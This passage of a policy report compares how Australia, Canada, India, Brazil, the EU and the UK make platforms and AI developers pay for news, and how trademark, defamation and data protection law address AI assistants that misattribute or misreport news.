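| Platform's choice | Cost | Who decides where the money goes |
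|---|---|---|
| Pay the charge | A$55 million | The government's formula |
| Sign only larger publishers | A$36.7 million | The platform |
| Sign only small and medium publishers | A$27.5 million | The platform |

ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news* cites government estimates that publishers would receive A$200–250 million a year if the platforms made deals, but A$350–400 million if all the platforms paid the charge.

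The discount favours small publishers, but a platform may still prefer a few large contracts because they take less negotiating. Payments to one news group can offset at most 25% of the charge, so payments to four large groups could offset all of it. In the example, each group would receive A$9.2 million. The platform would also need contracts with four others, but neither KPMG nor the law firm JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) mentions a minimum size for those contracts. The law's anti-avoidance rules might apply to payments that were obviously token.

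Any charge that platforms pay goes into a fund for news publishers. The national news agency (Australian Associated Press) and a grants programme for outlets with revenue below A$150,000 share the first 10%. Registered publishers divide the rest according to how many editorial workers they employ. Each worker at a small, regional or diverse-community outlet counts as 1.2 workers.

Suppose the fund holds A$300 million and the applicants have the equivalent of 5,000 workers after weighting. Each worker would bring in A$54,000 before weighting. A country newspaper with five workers would get A$324,000 with weighting, far more than the $20,000 a year that Poynter predicted small outlets would earn from AI licences. A national group with 1,000 workers and no weighting would get A$54 million.

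The country newspaper gets this money only if the platforms choose to pay the charge. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, points out that deals could leave the fund empty, and that a publisher with a deal can also claim from the fund. The fund may receive more in its first year because the law applies retroactively from January 2025, when some platforms had no qualifying deals. The first returns are due by the end of December 2026, so nobody outside the companies and the tax office can yet tell how much the platforms will pay.

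### Stand-alone AI assistants escape the Australian levy

The law does not count a service as a search service if it relies solely or primarily on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A search engine that only uses one to summarise its results still counts, so Google Search remains liable when it shows AI Overviews. ChatGPT and Gemini are probably exempt, although KPMG's description leaves some doubt about assistants that search the web before they answer.

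This exclusion could shrink the levy over time. If Australians ask Gemini questions they used to type into Google Search, advertising revenue may move from the taxed service to the untaxed one.

Some AI deals could still reduce a platform's bill. According to JWS, payments qualify if they support news production or relate to the group making a publisher's news available online. Under that wording, Meta could probably count a fee for showing an Australian newspaper's articles in its assistant. A fee for training alone would be harder to count, since training doesn't make an article available to anyone.

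Published accounts of the levy describe no requirement that a qualifying deal include attribution, accuracy or corrections. The 2021 code went slightly further. It requires a platform to give publishers notice of major changes to how it ranks news and to propose a way of recognising original reporting, but only once the Treasurer has designated that platform.

Australian law requires a news business to pass a professional standards test before it can register. If the Eastport Courier were Australian, a proper corrections policy might help it qualify for payment. But an assistant that ignored the Courier's correction about Hillside School would not break either law.

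### In Canada, Google paid and Meta left

Canada's Online News Act, in force since December 2023, requires large platforms to bargain with news businesses and go to arbitration if they can't agree. A platform can avoid this by paying a single collective. Google took that option, agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for a five-year exemption.

Government regulations set the price and the rules for dividing the money. Publishers share it according to how many employees produce online news (CRTC, 2024, the broadcasting regulator's decision approving the exemption). The public broadcaster can receive no more than 7% and other broadcasters no more than 30%. That leaves at least 61% for newspapers and online outlets after the collective takes up to 2% for administration.

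The collective paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses in the first year and began distributing the second year's money in March 2026, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026). The first-year payments averaged about C$209,000 per business. Small outlets receive much less, but they didn't need to hire a lawyer to negotiate with Google.

Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 rather than pay publishers. The block was still in place three years later, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. Canadian publishers lost readers as well as any payment from Meta. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated in 2024 that news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms.

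A Policy Options article (2026) calling for the law's repeal argues that short videos and influencers' commentary have filled the gap. But Meta may not have removed all the news. Hathout, in *Television coalition alleges Meta platforms still hosting Canadian news*, reports that a group of local television stations asked the regulator to make Meta bargain, alleging that their programmes still appear on its platforms. Meta did not respond to the application. If the stations are right, Meta has kept some of the benefit of news without paying.

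AI has given Meta a reason to negotiate again. Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for the Online News Act, says Meta has shown interest in licensing Canadian news for its AI products. Meta wants an exemption from the Act and legal clarity about using news in AI. In January 2026, the government had "no intention" of changing the Act, according to Osman and Patriquin (2026) in *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*.

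Google Search is the only service the Act currently regulates, so no company pays under it for a stand-alone AI assistant. Google's agreement bars publishers from suing over news that Google makes available as the Act permits. Several publishers worried that this clause could excuse AI training. Google replied that it covers only making news available on the regulated service. The regulator left the clause unchanged, so a court might have to decide what it covers if the parties disagreed.

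### India and Brazil would make developers pay for training

Under a bargaining code, a platform can argue about the price or leave. A compulsory licence replaces the negotiation with a fixed right to use the work and a fixed duty to pay. A committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one for AI training in December 2025. The government would need new legislation to carry out the plan, which has four parts:

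1. Developers may train on any protected work they can lawfully access, and the owner can't refuse.
2. A developer that sells the resulting AI product pays a percentage of its global revenue from it.
3. A government-appointed committee sets the percentage, which the courts can review.
4. A central non-profit body collects the money, and organisations for each type of work distribute it.

A small newspaper could claim payment without attracting a developer's interest. It might still receive very little, because it would share the money with authors, musicians, film-makers and every other newspaper.

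The newspaper would also lose the right to refuse training use of its work, so it could no longer demand attribution or a duty to correct errors in return for permission. This may be a small loss, because training licences are a poor basis for promises about individual answers, and the newspaper could still withhold a live feed.

A compulsory licence could include rules about conduct. India's existing licence for broadcasters requires them to announce the names of a work's authors. It also bars them from changing the work, except to shorten it or to make changes that broadcasting technically requires. Similar terms for AI would require attribution and, to a limited extent, accuracy. The committee's plan focuses on permission and payment.

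Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would let copyright owners forbid the use of their work for commercial AI development and would entitle them to payment if a developer uses it. The owner and developer would negotiate the price directly or through a collective, taking account of factors such as the developer's size and the effect on competition.

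The bill therefore creates a right to payment rather than a true compulsory licence. A small publisher could still face high legal costs unless it joined a collective. Developers would also have to disclose the protected works they used, but the copyright provisions wouldn't require an assistant to name a newspaper or report its articles accurately.

### Europe lets publishers refuse, then requires disclosure

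The EU's text-and-data-mining exception does not entitle publishers to a fee. Publishers that opt out have to negotiate their own price, so the opt-out is most useful to those whose work a developer wants enough to pay for.

The AI Act adds two copyright duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, these companies have had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

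Under the Commission's template for the summary, larger providers list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they scraped. The Courier's archive of 50,000 articles is bigger than most websites, so its domain could well be on the list. The newspaper would then learn that a developer had copied its site, but not which articles were copied, or whether the copy of the lead story was Monday's version or Wednesday's correction. The summary also doesn't cover what an assistant retrieves later to answer a question.

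Jurcys and Fenwick cite critics who doubt that disclosure helps anyone except major rightsholders, who can afford to act on it. Some members of the European Parliament want the law to go further and presume that a developer used protected work unless its records show otherwise. This would help small publishers more than a longer list of websites would, because the developer would have to produce the evidence.

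These EU copyright duties don't require attribution or accurate answers. Other laws, including new UK requirements on Google, deal with answers more directly.

### The case for law over contract

A law can cover publishers that nobody wants to sign deals with. In Canada, for example, 459 news businesses received money from Google in one year under the same formula, while OpenAI has news deals with a few dozen publishers at most. But Google is the only company that pays under the Canadian law.

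The terms of Google's agreement with the Canadian collective are also public, which has already helped publishers. One clause allowed Google to deduct from future payments any losses caused by the collective breaking the agreement. Publishers saw the clause during a public consultation and warned that it could endanger the whole fund. The regulator limited Google's deductions to the 2% set aside for administration.

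Australia's law provides less transparency. The levy and the distribution formula are public, but a platform that makes deals instead can keep their terms private. Readers may never learn what the platform promised, even though the government will know that it paid.

The third advantage is that a regulator can act when publishers can't. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about negotiating with news publishers. It found, among other things, that Google had trained its chatbot Bard on their articles without telling them. Publishers would have struggled to prove that on their own. But Canada's Online News Act has no rule against misreporting the news, so the country's regulator can't use it to fine a company whose AI assistant does so.

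### Would AI developers withdraw news too?

Platforms may stop carrying news if a law charges them for it, as happened in Canada. If such a law covered AI assistants, a developer could stop retrieving the Courier's articles, and its assistant would miss the paper's corrections.

Dropping news would probably harm an AI developer more than it harmed Meta, because people can scroll through Facebook without news, but an assistant that can't answer questions about current events is less useful. Meta's interest in Canadian news for its AI products is only weak evidence for this, since Meta has tied any agreement to an exemption from the Act.

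Australia has removed platforms' incentive to stop carrying news by charging them even if they carry none. A platform could still leave the country or try to keep its revenue below the threshold, but either would usually cost more than the 2.75% charge. A tax on AI developers' revenue would work the same way, as would India's plan, but neither would give developers a reason to prefer a corrected article to an outdated one.

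### Do large publishers capture the benefits?

Large publishers have influenced the rules. In August 2026 the Australian government lowered the maximum share of the charge that a platform could offset by paying any one news group, from 25% to 17%. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the companies employing the most journalists, and within about a week the government restored the higher limit, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). A platform can therefore cancel the charge by paying substantial sums to four news groups, instead of the at least six it would have needed at 17%.

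Independent and Green members of parliament proposed amendments to give small publishers' grants a larger share, but these failed. Small publishers had won some concessions before the vote, including the grants and an increase in their staff weighting from 1.1 to 1.2.

Canada's largest publishers and broadcasters also asked the regulator to exclude freelancers when dividing Google's money. Several small outlets wanted freelancers included because they rely on them more. The regulator excluded freelancers, citing the regulations' reference to employees.

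Private deals also concentrate money among large publishers, probably more than these laws do. A headcount formula pays the biggest newsrooms the most, but it still pays smaller ones. UTS concludes that every likely outcome in Australia benefits larger publishers, but it accepts that very small outlets could receive a regular share of unusually large sums.

### Does the money give governments influence over the press?

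The Australian minister can change the staff weightings and help define which outlets serve "diverse communities". The law also excludes from the staff count roles that mainly involve opinion or commentary. A minister would have some room to favour friendly publishers, although paying by headcount leaves less discretion than awarding grants on merit.

Canada's government is further removed from individual payments because an independent collective makes them. Its agreement with Google also forbids the company from undermining journalistic independence. There is no clear example of either country's government using these payments to punish a newspaper. But the harm would be hard to see, since an editor might soften a story without being asked.

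Dependence on a company's money creates a similar problem, though voters can't remove a company as they can a government. Google's Canadian exemption expires in October 2029, and hundreds of newsrooms will then have an interest in its renewal.

### Trade pressure and delay

Laws that mainly charge American technology companies also attract opposition from Washington. The White House called the Australian draft "foreign extortion", according to *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026). *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta argued the draft breached Australia's trade agreement with the United States. After the final changes, CCIA, the technology industry's trade body, still called for a "robust response" in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026).

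Australia went ahead with its law despite US trade pressure and raised the rate from the 2.25% in its April draft. A minister said the law would survive a US trade investigation (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*). Canada has kept its Act despite the US trade representative's objections. Trade pressure may still discourage smaller countries from passing similar laws.

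Delay has done more to make these laws less relevant. Australia announced its levy in December 2024 and will receive the first returns two years later, by which time many people will be asking AI assistants questions they once typed into a search engine. Companies can negotiate a contract to cover a new product in months. But Parliament could have covered assistants in 2026 and chose to leave them out, so delay doesn't fully explain why the law doesn't cover them.

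### Four conditions, four arrangements

The table applies the conditions for governance to the three legal designs and to private deals. The entries for compulsory licences describe proposals.

| Condition | Bargaining codes and levies | Compulsory licences or payment rights | Opt-out and disclosure | Private deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires conduct beyond payment | Hardly: no duties about AI answers in force | Disclosure in Brazil's bill | Yes: respect opt-outs and summarise training data | Often attribution and links, with no known accuracy or correction duty |
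| Someone can check | Yes, for payments | Probably, for revenue and payments | Partly, from a summary | Sometimes, from the developer's reports |
| Someone can enforce it | Tax office or regulator | Collecting body, owners or courts | European Commission and copyright owners | Normally only the two companies |
| Affects people outside the deal | Yes: funds many newsrooms, but Canadians lost news on Meta's platforms | Yes: could pay owners whom no developer would sign | Yes: protects publishers without a deal if they opt out | Yes, where readers see credit and links |

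## Which laws address attribution and accuracy directly?

Laws that make platforms pay for news barely address what AI assistants tell their users. One regulator, in the UK, has legally required Google since December 3, 2026 to take reasonable steps to credit publishers accurately in its AI search results, but it is unclear how far that duty covers misreporting. Elsewhere, someone harmed by a false answer usually has to rely on older laws that protect trademarks, reputations and personal data.

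### The UK's rules for Google search

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can impose conduct requirements on a company it has designated as having entrenched market power in a digital activity. It designated Google's search service in October 2025. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 3, 2026, imposed the first conduct requirement on any company. The requirement is final and runs until October 10, 2030, unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

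Most of the CMA's Publisher Conduct Requirement concerns publishers' control over how Google uses their content. Google must let any website withhold its content from training and retrieval, both for AI search features such as AI Overviews and for the Gemini assistant. It can't demote a publisher in ordinary search results for doing so. From March 2027, Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages from retrieval for the AI search features. Google doesn't have to remove content that its models have already learned, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*.

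The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI search features, and to give users a clear way to open the source. Google can weigh attribution against users' experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity". Many publishers and other respondents wanted a firmer rule, such as "prominent" attribution. Google opposed any rule, arguing that it already had good reason to name its sources. It also objected to a draft that referred to sources making a "significant contribution" to an answer, saying it might have to list dozens of irrelevant ones. The CMA dropped that phrase.

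The attribution rule doesn't cover Gemini. It applies only to content that Google's search crawler collected, so an article that reached Google solely through a licensed feed would seem not to be covered. It also applies only to answers shown to people in the UK. The Eastport Courier would benefit if someone in London asked about Eastport's water, but the rule wouldn't help the parent in Eastport.

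### Google must explain its errors, but has no accuracy target

The CMA requires Google to publish an explanation of how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI search features, including how it deals with mistakes. The CMA doesn't set a limit on mistakes, and accepts that these features "cannot always be completely accurate".

Under an earlier draft, Google was expected to publish figures on factuality. The CMA removed this expectation partly because Google's rivals would not have to publish theirs, so nobody could compare them. It added that it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. The EBU's 2025 study found far more problems in Gemini's answers than in its rivals', but it tested the Gemini assistant, not AI Overviews. The CMA's point about comparison is an argument for making every large developer publish error rates, but the CMA can't do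 that through conduct requirements unless it designates each of them.

A publisher could argue that crediting it with something it never reported is inaccurate attribution, which Google must take reasonable steps to avoid. Google could reply that the CMA dealt with factuality separately and required only an explanation. Friday's answer could lead to this dispute because it credited the Courier but exaggerated its report.

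Some publishers also asked for a complaints process for requesting corrections. The CMA refused because Google might have to act on complaints from a large share of the billions of websites in its index. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside Google's answers, and to publishers' ability to withdraw the affected content.

Withdrawal is a poor substitute for a correction. If the Courier withdrew its story about the schools, Google would also have to stop using the corrected version and might rely on an uncorrected rewrite instead. The number of websites is also a weak reason to refuse newspapers in particular, since the CMA could have limited the process to established news publishers.

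Google must tell publishers how they can flag inaccurate or missing attribution, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google has no deadline for responding.

### Monitoring and penalties

The CMA monitors Google mainly through reports that Google writes. Google must submit these every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that, and must publish a version of them. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided against one, but it can commission an expert report later or open an investigation.

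The CMA may judge whether the attribution rule works by counting the links in AI answers or gathering evidence on whether users trust them. Neither method would detect the error in Friday's answer, but checking a sample of answers against the articles they cite would.

If Google breaks the rules, the CMA can order it to comply and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A formal investigation should normally end within six months. The 2024 Act also lets anyone who loses money because of a breach sue to recover it. One wrong answer would probably not be enough to prove a breach, because the publisher would have to show that Google had failed to take reasonable steps.

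The rules have already had some effect outside the UK. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) reports that Google launched an opt-out for AI search on the day the CMA imposed the requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, calls it a global opt-out. Nothing suggests that Google has accepted the attribution duty in other countries.

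### The EU is still investigating

The EU has no equivalent rule. In December 2025 it opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of web publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the main questions are whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and whether it gives itself access to content that rival developers can't get.

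In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out. Stanciuc explains that publishers that stay in may lose clicks to the AI summary, but those that opt out may disappear from the part of the page that people see first. The UK's ban on downranking doesn't solve this problem, because it protects a publisher's position only in the ordinary results.

Five French publishing and digital marketing groups filed a complaint with the Commission in October, about three months after AI Overviews reached France. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that their public statement concerns visibility, traffic, business models and control over content. Rijo doesn't list inaccurate answers among the concerns. The statement includes no traffic figures, and the groups haven't published the complaint.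 The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue, but competition cases like this often take years.

The European Commission has already fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Of this, €460 million was for favouring its own services in search and the rest was for restrictions in its app store, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Talks continue on how the search decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Tech Policy Press' *The high stakes behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA fine*. The outcome might change how prominently Google displays AI answers, but it would not require those answers to be accurate.

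### Trademark law and false credit

In October 2024 the publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity in New York. They accuse it of copying their work and of crediting them with text that its software made up. For the second claim, they rely on the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, which forbids using a name in a way likely to confuse people about where something came from or who approved it.

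Only a business with a commercial interest in the name can bring such a claim, so a misled reader can't. The publisher has to prove that it owns the name, that the developer used it in commerce without permission, and that confusion was likely. The developer may argue that it used the name only to refer to the newspaper, which the law often allows, but this defense is much weaker when the newspaper never published the statement attributed to it.

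In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case or move it out of New York, but did not decide whether the invented text broke trademark law. The publishers' case against Cohere has gone a little further. According to their complaint, Cohere's model was asked for a Guardian article about survivors of the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, and produced a text under the Guardian's name that confused the attack with a mass shooting in Nova Scotia. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon allowed the trademark claims to proceed, deciding only that the publishers could win if they proved what they alleged.

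Trademark law is less helpful to a newspaper that gets no credit. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company repackaged an old television series as its own without crediting the makers. The US Supreme Court held that the Lanham Act's rule on false origin did not cover this, because the rule concerns who produced the goods on sale, not who created the ideas in them. A newspaper therefore could not use this rule to demand credit for a true story, though it might still stop an assistant from crediting it with a false one. The announced licences, by contrast, promise credit but don't mention invented stories.

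### Defamation

A person or company can sue for defamation over a false statement that damages their reputation. In the US, a private person generally has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent, while a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Both standards are hard to apply when software generated the statement and no one at the company read it.

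Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its limits and he soon found that the answer was wrong. The court also found no evidence of negligence, and Walters had suffered no loss.

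That decision depended heavily on its facts, including that the user had the lawsuit at hand to check, which most people who ask about the news don't. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a stronger claim of loss. It sued Google in 2025 over AI search results that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

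In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction ordering xAI to stop repeating a claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had made the claim in a post on the social network X. Campact says it relies on donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Under German law, a claimant doesn't have to prove negligence to get such an order, and the company can be fined if it repeats the claim.

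Defamation law compensates only the person described, even if the people misled also suffered. So neither the journalist who received the false answer about Walters nor the users who saw Grok's post could have sued for defamation.

### The data protection duty of accuracy

European data protection law comes closest to requiring corrections without a negotiated agreement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand correction or erasure of inaccurate data about themselves without proving financial loss, and the organisation normally has a month to respond.

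Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained about OpenAI in March 2025 with the help of noyb, an Austrian privacy group. ChatGPT's output had falsely stated that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, alongside correct details about his home town and the number of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the same story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

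An earlier complaint was about a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it, which would also have hidden other information about the person. As far as is publicly known, neither complaint has led to an order to correct the model.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. Two weeks later it set conditions for resuming. One was that OpenAI let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements about them corrected, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a request form, and ChatGPT returned to Italy before the end of April.

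This shows that a regulator can get an AI developer to provide a correction procedure within weeks. But the GDPR protects only living people. It would help a head teacher whom ChatGPT had misquoted, but it does not cover the false claim about Hillside's water, which is about a building. The Courier also has no right under the GDPR to have answers about itself corrected, because it is a company.

### Do the EU's digital laws cover everyday errors?

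The Digital Services Act requires search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism. Google Search is on the European Commission's list of services that must comply. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, which is above the threshold.

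Repeated false answers about an election could be a systemic risk. In May 2024 the Commission formally demanded that Microsoft provide information about Bing's AI features, citing "hallucinations" that could mislead voters. A single wrong answer about one town's schools is unlikely to qualify. The Act also lets people report illegal content to the companies that host it, but a false sentence about tap water usually isn't illegal.

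In October 2025, Italy's federation of newspaper publishers tested how far the Act applies by asking the national communications regulator to act on AI Overviews. Its complaint cited both lost traffic and the risk of misinformation. Publishers can supply evidence through such complaints, but the regulator decides whether to pursue them.

The EU's AI Act sets accuracy standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but ordinary news assistants are not in that category. Their main duties concern transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with AI and marking generated content. An assistant could meet these duties and still invent a quotation. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce systemic risks, but the Act defines these in terms of large-scale harm.

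### Who should decide what is accurate?

When the EBU published its study of AI assistants in 2025, it asked regulators, both at EU level and in individual countries, to apply the laws they already have on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. It also wanted independent monitoring of the assistants to continue. Enforcing existing laws would be quicker than passing a new one, but the Digital Services Act contains no general duty to summarise an article correctly.

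Critics of stronger rules worry about officials deciding what is true. Under Singapore's law on online falsehoods, a minister who considers a statement of fact false, and thinks that acting is in the public interest, can order its publisher to display a correction. The publisher can appeal, but generally has to comply first. Human rights groups say the government has used the law against its critics. If a similar power applied to AI assistants, a government could make them repeat its version of a disputed event in millions of answers.

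US law would probably prevent this. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that had made it a crime for a man to lie about holding the Medal of Honor. The leading opinion warned against letting the government list subjects on which false statements are punishable. The First Amendment still permits lawsuits over defamation and some other specific harms. Courts have not settled whether the amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Users may also have their own right to receive information.

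The objection about truth is weaker against an accuracy duty, because a regulator could decide what the Courier reported about the water without deciding whether the report was true. Some disputes over paraphrases would still be difficult. An American court might also reject a government rule on how companies must describe the news, even one that required only faithfulness to the original reporting.

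A contract avoids much of this problem because the developer agrees to the duty. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a political consultant anonymity and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise. By the same reasoning, a US court could probably enforce an accuracy clause that a legislature could not impose.

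### One false quotation under each law

Suppose ChatGPT and a Google AI Overview tell users in London, Hamburg and New York that the Guardian quoted a Hamburg head teacher as saying, "We knew about the lead for months." In this invented example, the head teacher never said it and the Guardian never reported it.

| Route | Who can act | Likely speed | Could other readers benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
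| Licence with OpenAI | The Guardian, if a clause covers invented quotations | Hours to weeks, depending on the contract | Yes, if OpenAI fixes the answer for everyone |
| UK conduct requirement | The CMA, or the Guardian if it loses money | Up to six months once an investigation opens | Yes, UK users of Google search |
| EU competition law | European Commission | Probably years | Only indirectly, through fairer terms for publishers |
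| US trademark law | The Guardian | Weeks for an urgent order, years for a judgment | Yes, if a court bans the false credit |
| Defamation | The head teacher, and possibly the Guardian | Weeks for an order in Germany, about two years in Walters's case | Yes, where the order applies |
| Data protection | The head teacher | A month for the company's reply, longer for a regulator | Yes, if the company removes the claim from all answers |
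| Digital Services Act | European Commission or a national regulator | Months or years | Yes, but only if the error is part of a wider risk |
| AI Act | Probably nobody, for this error alone | No clear route | No |

The Guardian's announced terms with OpenAI require only attribution and links, so the licence may not help here, although it looks like the fastest route. The false quotation could meet both requirements if ChatGPT named the newspaper and linked to its website. The specimen correction duty would not fit well either, because it applies when the publisher has corrected an article, and here there is no such article. The clause would have to cover statements that the publisher never made.

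In Europe, the head teacher has the strongest legal position, but can act only after learning that the quotation exists, which might never happen. The head teacher has data protection rights and the Guardian has its licence and trademark, but neither can use the other's.

An order to remove this quotation also wouldn't stop the assistant from inventing another. The UK requirement is better suited to repeated errors because it applies to Google's whole system, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT.

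People who have already read the quotation may never learn that it was false. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The head teacher could argue that this includes the users who received the answer, and OpenAI may well have records of which accounts received it. No regulator is publicly known to have applied the rule to an AI assistant in this way.
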